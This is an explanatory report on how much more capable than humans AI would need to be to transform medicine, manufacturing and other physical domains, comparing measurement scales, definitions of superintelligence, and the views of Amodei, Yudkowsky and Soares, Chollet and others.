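# How much smarter than humans AI must be to transform the physical world, and how hard that level is to reach

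## The question and how "smarter" is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some mental work better than any person, and several companies are trying to build systems that do nearly all of it better. Forecasts of what would follow include cures for most diseases and factories that build more factories. These forecasts depend on two quantities that nobody has measured. One is how far above human ability an AI would have to be to cause changes that large in the physical world. The other is how much research, computing power and time it would take to reach that level from today's AI.

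In this report, the "required level" is the ability an AI would need to transform the physical world, and the "step" is the distance between the best current AI and that level. Sotala asked two similar questions in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, namely how much more capable than people AI could become, and how easily, in time and resources, anyone could get it there. The first question is about the upper limit of AI's ability, and the required level may be well below that limit. For some technologies, the required level could instead be above the limit, and then no amount of effort would be enough.

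The size of an improvement in AI and the difficulty of achieving it are separate matters. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (TheZvi) reports that Anthropic will run its Claude Fable 5.2 model 2.5 times faster for double the price, so a buyer can get a large gain in speed just by paying more. A much smaller gain in reliability may be harder to achieve. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that for a task like autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts, with anything less reliable equally useless. Going from 99.9% to 99.999% correct hardly changes a test score and may take more work than all the progress before it. An estimate of how far AI must surpass the best scientists, whether slightly or a hundredfold, is therefore not enough to predict when it will do so.

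The Industrial Revolution is a common yardstick for a very large effect. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would have at least that much impact, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In medicine, an effect of this size would mean finding cures within years, rather than over a century, for most of the diseases that now kill people. In manufacturing, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of atom-by-atom production at large scale. In a third case, robots and automated factories make more robots and factories, so output can double without twice as many workers.

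In each case, the effect counts only once the thing exists. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture it, ship it and give it to each recipient. The required level of AI probably also differs between effects. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that even an AI far above human level might not cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Any single figure for the required level therefore combines several thresholds that could be far apart.

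### Speed, number and quality

Sotala reviews three ways a machine can outdo people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. It can think faster, it can consist of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group, or it can think much better than a person and at least as fast.

Speed is the easiest to observe. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on software tasks that they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI-testing nonprofit METR updates as it measures new models. The agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would try, look something up and try again.

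Anyone with enough computers can increase the number of AIs by copying one exactly, including whatever it has learned, and running the copies side by side. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's. The leading companies now employ thousands. But copies can share a task only if it can be split into parts that can be done separately. METR describes a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, however, can take a series of fixes, each of which exposes the next problem. Extra copies may also duplicate each other's efforts.

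Quality is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom illustrated it with other animals, which cannot reach human cognitive abilities even when people train them intensively. Sotala comes closer to a measure, describing an agent as more intelligent if it needs fewer observations to learn which of its actions will best achieve its goals. This matters for physical work because an AI that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them. More time may also not help at all with some problems. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, and it isn't obvious that any number of years would have been enough.

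Definitions of superintelligence combine the three in different proportions. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand people working for ten years supply 100,000 person-years, while a million expert-level copies running at human speed would supply a million person-years in one year. Measured in hours of work, number alone could therefore meet the requirement, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Whether the copies would beat the experts depends on how well the problem divides and how much the copies' ideas differ.

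### Three scales and what they leave out

The oldest scale is position within the spread of human ability. Psychologists express it in standard deviations, which measure how widely a population scatters around its average. By convention, IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% smarter than average. Lewis adds that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the makers of the scale defined them as equal. The scale ranks people but doesn't measure how much more one person gets done than another. Lewis's example is the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times faster than a typical professional or kick the ball ten times harder. Yet the best players can be orders of magnitude ahead of the rest in earnings and championships. The scale also has no people to rank at the level of a superhuman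 AI.

Time horizon is the scale that AI forecasters use most. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

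P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

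The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success (with a range of 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours for 80%. Extrapolating from those two points with a curve of the same form gives about 45 seconds for 99% success. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Still, the extrapolation suggests that a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time is far from being able to do 12 hours of work unsupervised.

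METR also acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and that its human testers start without prior context, like a new hire. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also warns that its current task set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that range.

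Effective compute measures what goes into an AI. It multiplies computing power by how efficiently the software uses it, so halving the computation needed for the same result counts the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly trends: computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and software efficiency by 3. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

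This measure doesn't show how much ability the computation produces. Each tenfold increase in computation might add the same fixed amount of ability, or ability might grow in proportion to computation, and Genewein and colleagues treat anything in between as possible. The measure is also circular, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its summer 2026 update. Finding out how much more efficient software has become requires comparing systems of equal capability, which already requires some other measure of capability.

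### Why "ten times smarter" has no unit

One year of recent progress looks quite different on these scales. Effective compute rises roughly tenfold. Time horizon rises eightfold, at the recent doubling time of about four months that the AI Futures Project cites. By the project's reckoning, the best models now stand at 161 and gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from scores on about 50 tests. Calling that a 9% gain would be meaningless because the index's scale is arbitrary. Lewis notes that the model GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale.

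Lewis's general point is that one quantity can be called a multiple of another only on a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Kelvin is such a scale, but Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Test scores have a zero, but scoring nothing seldom means having no ability at all, and someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4.

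The odds of winning a contest can be doubled in an exact sense, but they don't reliably measure how much better one contestant is than another. They nearly do in chess. But a program that wins 99.9% of its coding contests against another has odds of about 1,000 to 1, and hardly anyone would call it a thousand times better at programming. Even in chess, the best engines never lose to people, which would make them infinitely better on the odds scale, though much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

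Time horizon has a true zero and real multiples, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis compares two consecutive models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If minutes were units of ability, this single version update would have added more ability than the whole prior history of AI. His explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability show up as exponential gains in minutes. The data also fit an alternative he grants, in which minutes are the true measure of ability and human intuition compresses them, much as the ear compresses loudness.

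People can still agree that one gap is bigger than another without having a unit for either, and particular results have their own units, such as experiments per discovery or dollars per unit of useful work. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad general ones, because they are closest to what people care about. An estimate of how many times smarter AI must be is informative only if it comes with the quantity being multiplied, as in "ten times as many useful results per experiment", which somebody could check.

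### The definition of ASI, worked through

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has the most precisely defined target in the forecasting literature. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. To count as "much better", an ASI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

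Distance is measured in standard deviations. One finds the share of people the AI outperforms and looks up where that share falls on a bell curve. For a machine that outperforms everyone, the group imagines an endless supply of new people drawn from the same distribution, as if from parallel Earths. Suppose the best human at some task is one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would then be about 14.3 standard deviations above it, a level that fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would reach. Nobody has data on what a bell curve means that far from the median.

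Turning this into a multiple takes a further assumption, that each standard deviation multiplies useful output by the same factor. Ability then lies on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal ratios and doubling a distance squares the ratio:

log(ASI / best) = 2 × log(best / median), so ASI / best = (best / median)²

If the best human is 4 times as good as the median, an ASI is 16 times as good as the best human and 64 times as good as the median. If the best is 10 times the median, the ASI is 100 times the best and 1,000 times the median. In sprinting, someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. By the same rule, the sprinting equivalent of an ASI would be four times as fast as the professional and would finish in 2.5 seconds.

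The ratio of 4 has some support. In the summer 2026 update, members of the AI Futures Project estimated that the ratio between top and median AI researchers in research taste is 4 to 4.35. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. These estimates are judgments about one skill in one profession, partly informed by a forthcoming test. The ratio of 10 is a round number for comparison. Because the rule squares the ratio, going from 4 to 10 raises the required lead more than sixfold.

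Using a logarithm affects the result even more. If the same gaps are measured by subtraction, with the median human at 1 and the best at 4, the gap between them is 3. An ASI twice that far above the best human is at 10, only 2.5 times the best human's level. If the best human is at 10 instead, the ASI is at 28, or 2.8 times the best. The same one-sentence definition therefore gives a lead of anywhere from 2.5 to 100 times, depending on a choice of scale that no experiment has settled.

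Two details of the definition also affect how high the bar is. First, the "median professional" is hypothetical. It is the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, had trained for the job, so the bar doesn't depend on how selective each profession is. Second, the AI Futures Project requires an ASI to be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs at the superhuman standard, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The definition doesn't require curing a disease or building a factory. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still fall short of the level required for some physical technology, or reach the level required for another well before it qualified as an ASI.

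### Where the best AI stands in late 2026

The lower end of the step is uneven. In mathematics, the best systems have solved problems that no one else had. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid acted on by an outside force, can blow up to infinity in finite time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. AI has also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and a single batch of runs generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. TheZvi reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

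Software is similar. AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line project, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Metavert reports that METR estimated in May that the models companies were then using internally had probably reached a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, about two working days. METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

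The models did worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. When Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its office, none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

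The size of the shortfall depends on whose tasks are counted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeed 46% of the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly that length, a quarter or less of the 16 hours on METR's tidier tasks. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because OpenAI estimates how long the tasks take people, while METR mostly measures it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do at real work. This seems right as a warning against treating METR's hours as hours of office work, and METR gives the same warning. It is weaker as evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's figure rose to 46% from 23% in March.

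Physical skill is further behind but improving. Anthropic reports, in an announcement quoted by TheZvi, that robots controlled by Fable 5.2 have unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and that the model beat most systems built specifically for controlling robots on a public test with a simulated two-armed robot.

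## Three views of how large a lead is needed

People disagree about how much smarter than humans AI would have to be to transform the physical world. Some think AI as good as the best experts would be enough, provided it was fast and ran in millions of copies. Others think AI can become far more capable than people, and that even a small lead could be decisive. A third group doubts that AI could do much better than the best human teams at many of the tasks that matter. These views differ both on how far AI can surpass human ability and on how much the extra ability would accomplish.

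### Expert-level AI, fast and widely copied

The fullest case that expert level is enough comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his target "powerful AI" and defines it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering.
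- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and does so with more skill than the most capable people.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.
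- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

The first property requires thinking only somewhat better than that of the best humans, so most of the advantage comes from speed and number. Amodei repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and illustrated it with an imagined country of 50 million people. All of them are much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and each takes ten mental actions for every one that anyone else takes. Together they would do 500 million years' worth of top-level thinking each calendar year. The tenfold speed is cautious, since the same passage describes AI as running hundreds of times faster than people.

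Amodei bases his argument that this is enough on an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks intelligence works the same way, since science also needs inputs such as experiments, data and permission to run trials. He believes thinking is the scarce input for the most important discoveries in biology, so an enormous supply of expert thinking would greatly speed them up. If all goes well, he expects it to defeat most diseases within five to ten years. Once thinking is plentiful, the other inputs limit progress, and making the AI even smarter helps less and less.

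He therefore rejects two extreme forecasts. He thinks the forecast that superior intelligence would remake the world in days ignores the time it takes to build hardware and grow cells. He also disagrees that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, saying he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that nothing would make AI progress stop at this level. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agrees with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability and implicitly treats progress as mostly ending there. A country of geniuses would work on AI research, robotics and more efficient computing, among other things. It wouldn't stay at the same level of ability, so asking what it would accomplish over several years at a constant level would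 be mostly the wrong question.

Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine" because of diminishing returns to intelligence. So he expects progress to continue but doubts that the extra ability would change the outside world much faster.

Amodei gives no number for how quickly the returns diminish, and his essay contains a reason to think they might diminish slowly. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time, for example by inventing a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A smarter AI might invent such methods sooner, so how long an input stays fixed could depend on how smart the AI is.

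A reader in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology* gave a second reply. Even if the future holds 50 trillion supergeniuses thinking 10,000 times faster than people, the reader argued, the path there goes through something like 50 million geniuses at ten times human speed, and those numbers roughly follow from existing plans. This is a good answer to the question of what level is required. If the country of geniuses can cause the large changes, a later system would affect only how far and how fast those changes go. But the reply assumes that the geniuses would have time to cause them before something smarter replaced them.

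If expert-level AI is enough, it may not be far off. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were starting to do PhD-level and professional work, and that they were already beyond that in coding. Their weak point is judgment: in November, METR found a model that proves theorems but designs useless tests, and such a model does not yet meet a definition that covers most fields.

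### A lead far beyond people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect AI to go much further. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on If Anyone Builds It, their book's companion website, they start from the premise that human brains are nowhere near the physical limits on thinking. They say machines could get close to those limits, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences, even before the quality of their thinking improves. Their other premise is that a strong advantage in just one or two of these ways may be decisive.

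The blog Technically Exists (2018) gives a separate argument for the first premise. Civilisation requires some minimum level of intelligence, and humans may be close to it. It would be quite a coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum that the laws of physics allow. This is a reasonable argument that intelligence can exceed ours, but it doesn't show by how much, or how useful the extra intelligence would be.

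Yudkowsky and Soares put a number on one dimension, speed. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They then suppose, generously, that reproducing one firing, or "spike", takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row:

1,000,000,000 switchings per second ÷ (1,000 switchings per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000

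A machine built this way could think human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person. It would get through a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

The figure of 1,000 operations includes only steps that must happen one after another. Leaving out simultaneous operations is sensible for a speed limit, since a brain does most of its work in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they count only the steps needed to represent a spike, not those the neuron needs to "decide" whether to fire. Nobody knows how long that second chain of steps is, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it had to be much longer than a thousand. The speed-up is inversely proportional to the number of sequential steps, so it would be 100-fold with 100,000 steps and would disappear with 10 million.

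The calculation leaves out cost. To run at transistor speed, the machine would need separate circuitry for every neuron, all working at once. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at 500 transistors per neuron, recording which ones are firing would take about 43 trillion transistors, not counting the circuitry for the connections between them. Signals would also need time to travel between chips. A component's speed therefore sets an upper limit on how fast a mind could run, but we can't use it to estimate how fast an affordable one would run.

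Existing systems are much slower than this ceiling. When Amodei wrote in 2024, AI could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20, which he put at 10 to 100 times human speed. Larger models tended to run slower and better chips tended to run them faster, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out. METR finds that AI agents complete whole software tasks only several times faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares were asking what physics permits, so these speeds don't refute them. But a forecast that assumes AI workers are 10,000 times faster than humans uses a speed at least 100 times higher than those Amodei reported.

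The calculation also leaves out quality. A faster mind of the same quality has more time to think, but it might keep missing the same ideas. Data could be an obstacle to producing much better thinking through ordinary training. Companies now improve their models partly with examples from human experts. Forethought, a research group, points out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that no such examples exist above human level, so AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. It expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because models can already surpass human examples by practising with rewards for success, and might also do so by thinking for longer. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more sceptical. He argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research itself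 consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn.

The most serious problem with expecting a huge effect from faster thought is that an AI would still have to wait for experiments. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-day experiment would feel like 27 years. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare developing technology to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

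They reply that thinking can replace some of the experiments. A better reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many crude tests in parallel, or combine several into one experiment whose results only a very capable mind could interpret. It can also skip a test by building a device that works whichever theory is true. People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Engineers test software constantly because testing is cheap, but they plan a space probe for years and equip it with instruments that they can use for new experiments later.

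Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are less convincing about the size of the effect. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, a saving of 13%, although researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but it was not tested on new data until the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait held nothing up because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. That is a fair point about relativity, but they chose a case in which the deciding data already existed. It is unknown how often such data already exist for an untested drug or a new alloy, and the value of a very large lead in ability depends heavily on the answer.

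Their example of a small lead being enough is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without having different brains. But an AI only has to be better than a rival to defeat it, while curing a disease takes a level of ability that an AI slightly better than every human scientist may or may not reach. Conquest is therefore better evidence about which group would win than about how capable an AI must be to develop a physical technology.

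### People already near a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence rising ever higher. In 2017 he wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than as the skills it already has.

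Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, in posts from March 2026 that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further polishing hardly matters. He accepts that smart people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

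An upper bound on learning efficiency limits AI's possible lead over people, but that limit could be tiny or enormous. Suppose a perfect learner needs 80 examples to master something and a person needs 100. The person's efficiency is 80%, and an AI can be at most 1.25 times as efficient. If the perfect learner needs just one example, the person's efficiency is 1%, and an AI could be up to 100 times as efficient. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, takes the bound to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the simpler ones. No real computer can carry it out exactly, so we cannot directly measure how close people come to it.

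Smith argues that the ceiling might be low because, if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even unlimited computing power can't extract more than the data contain. He suggests this is why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any other smart person when recommending a place for lunch. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, call the part of an outcome that nobody can predict "irreducible error". They think human performance is close to the limit set by this error in many areas, and that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where AI could far surpass us.

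More data would help less than one might expect in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every *D* days, the forecast stays useful for about

*T* = *D* × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds only about 20 days. Amodei makes the same point, so people who disagree about much else accept this limit.

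Chaos limits prediction, but a lot of engineering depends on control instead. A commenter on Smith's Noahpinion post noted that most machines rely on simple controllers that respond quickly when something drifts off course, so nobody has to predict the drift far in advance. The commenter concluded that AI would add little here, because the gains from AI control have seemed marginal even in cases like fusion reactors. Both points seem partly right. Chaos is less of a barrier to new technology than to forecasting, but getting past it may not take much intelligence.

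Towell argues against Chollet that being close to the optimum for one kind of problem doesn't mean being close for all of them. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time, and may never see a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which solved a problem that researchers with supercomputers had failed to solve for decades.

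He also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method is best across all possible problems. The theorem is weaker evidence than AlphaFold because it covers vast numbers of patternless problems that nobody would need to solve. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built. That would save his claim about people with tools, but only by counting AI as one of the tools, and we could then no longer use the claim to judge how much AI could add.

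Mathematics is now strong evidence against a low ceiling in at least one field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The computer-checked proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Because most of the original lines were unnecessary, the proof's original length is weaker evidence that people had failed to prove the conjecture because it took too much work.

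Small improvements can multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, compares two programmers. If one needs twice as many steps as the other and takes twice as long over each, the project takes four times as long. A classic puzzle shows how much the choice of steps matters. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15. To find how far the fly travels, one can add up its ever-shorter trips as an infinite series or, in fewer steps, notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

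Reliability multiplies too. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time, the project succeeds 12% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds 82% of the time. In Chollet's terms, the ball has become only slightly rounder, yet the project is almost seven times as likely to work. Small gains have this large an effect only when they multiply. Doing each of 20 consecutive stages 10% faster makes the whole project 10% faster, and a team that can spot and repeat a failed step gains much less from getting it right the first time.

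It is still unclear which pattern is more common in research. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. The lower figure is plausible if progress comes mostly from a steady series of small experiments. The higher figure would require that people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data already support.

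Smith still expects something like another industrial revolution, even if machines never think much better than people, for three reasons. Companies can get more AI workers, but not more human ones, by building data centres and robots. No single employee of the German company Zeiss fully knows the many small tricks behind its nearly perfect mirrors, but AI with enough sensors could learn them. And AI may be able to exploit regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, as it already does with language. This last reason is the most speculative, but if it is right, AI would be doing a kind of science that people can't, and the ceiling would apply mainly to the kinds of thinking people are already good at.

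Smith is therefore fairly close to Amodei on the required level. Both expect AIs of roughly expert quality to have very large effects through their number, speed and memory. Amodei thinks better minds are possible but would add less than people imagine, while Smith thinks they may not be possible. This difference would matter for any technology that no amount of expert-level thinking could produce. If Amodei is right, a later, smarter AI might still produce it, but if better minds are impossible, no AI ever could.

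### What would separate the three views

Narayanan and Kapoor have made one testable prediction. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. If AI clearly and repeatedly outperformed them, that would be evidence against a performance ceiling in an area Narayanan and Kapoor chose themselves. It would be only weak evidence about medicine or manufacturing, where researchers can run experiments instead of waiting for events.

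A more direct test would vary the quality of thought and hold everything else constant. Researchers could give successive AI models, and a team of top experts with ordinary software, the same laboratory, the same number of experiments and the same deadline, and count the useful results. They would need to do this both where experiments are slow and expensive, as in animal studies, and where they are quick and cheap, as in software or simulation. The three views imply different results once the models have passed the best experts:

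| View | Slow, expensive experiments | Quick, cheap experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Expert level is enough | Smarter models add little | Smarter models keep adding a lot |
| A large lead is possible and decisive | Smarter models keep adding a lot | Smarter models keep adding a lot |
| People are near a ceiling | Smarter models add little | Smarter models add little |

Every model would have to work on the same new problems, because otherwise a slowdown might only mean that the easy discoveries had run out. The results in mathematics belong in the right-hand column, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to grow or react. They are evidence against a ceiling in mathematics, but they don't help us choose between Amodei's view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the two views differ only where experiments are slow.

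The lead needed may also vary by field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking AI on a single scale of intelligence. They expect it to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others, with surprising errors even where it is strong. In that case, if smarter models brought a large gain in protein design, we could not infer that they would bring one in clinical medicine or in building factories.

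## What differences in ability have bought in nature, history and games

Nobody has run a laboratory comparison that would show which of these views is right. The closest substitutes are recorded cases of minds or groups with unequal ability, such as apes and humans, or chess engines and grandmasters.

### Brains and culture

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference evolved in only about five million years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes this as evidence against the idea that each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Brains did not have to grow a hundredfold between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo sapiens*.

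He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that kept the saving. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that improvements in how the brain worked made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

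His third argument is about timing. In the fossil record, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished steeply, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. But nobody has measured how much intelligence rose in either interval. Yudkowsky relies on brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires, which he thinks suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger, in which case the later gains could have been harder to get than the dates suggest.

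He answers with a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 10,000, a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. A 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,000. If the benefit of each improvement had collapsed, brains would have almost stopped evolving. This is a good argument about reproductive success, but that is a poor measure of the ability to invent things. Yudkowsky himself points out that the mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

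The hominid record is therefore fair evidence that returns didn't collapse on the way up to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about returns beyond that level. Yudkowsky says we can infer very little from the fourfold growth in brain size about what a larger brain of the same design would achieve, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in the design. We also can't infer how long engineers would need for a similar improvement from the five million years that evolution took.

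A rival explanation is that the human lead comes largely from culture. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suggests that people might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but have language and can build up knowledge over generations. The essay concludes that we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", because language would be a one-time gain that AI could not repeat by becoming smarter.

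History partly fits this explanation. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only in the last 12,000 years or so. Yudkowsky similarly thinks the eleventh and twenty-first centuries differ mainly because discoveries had time to build on one another. People with much the same brains have made both stone tools and jet engines, so individual intelligence is a poor guide to how much a group can change the physical world. This supports the case for expert-level AI, which would start with everything people have written down.

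But culture and intelligence depend on each other. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from one brain to another. A reader of the LessWrong essay added that AI could share knowledge far better than people do, since an exact copy loses nothing, while a human expert's student may never match the teacher. If sharing knowledge gave humans their lead, better sharing might give AI a larger one. Yudkowsky also raises the counterargument that going from no shared knowledge to a little may be worth more than going from a little to perfect sharing, though nobody knows how much of the possible benefit people already get.

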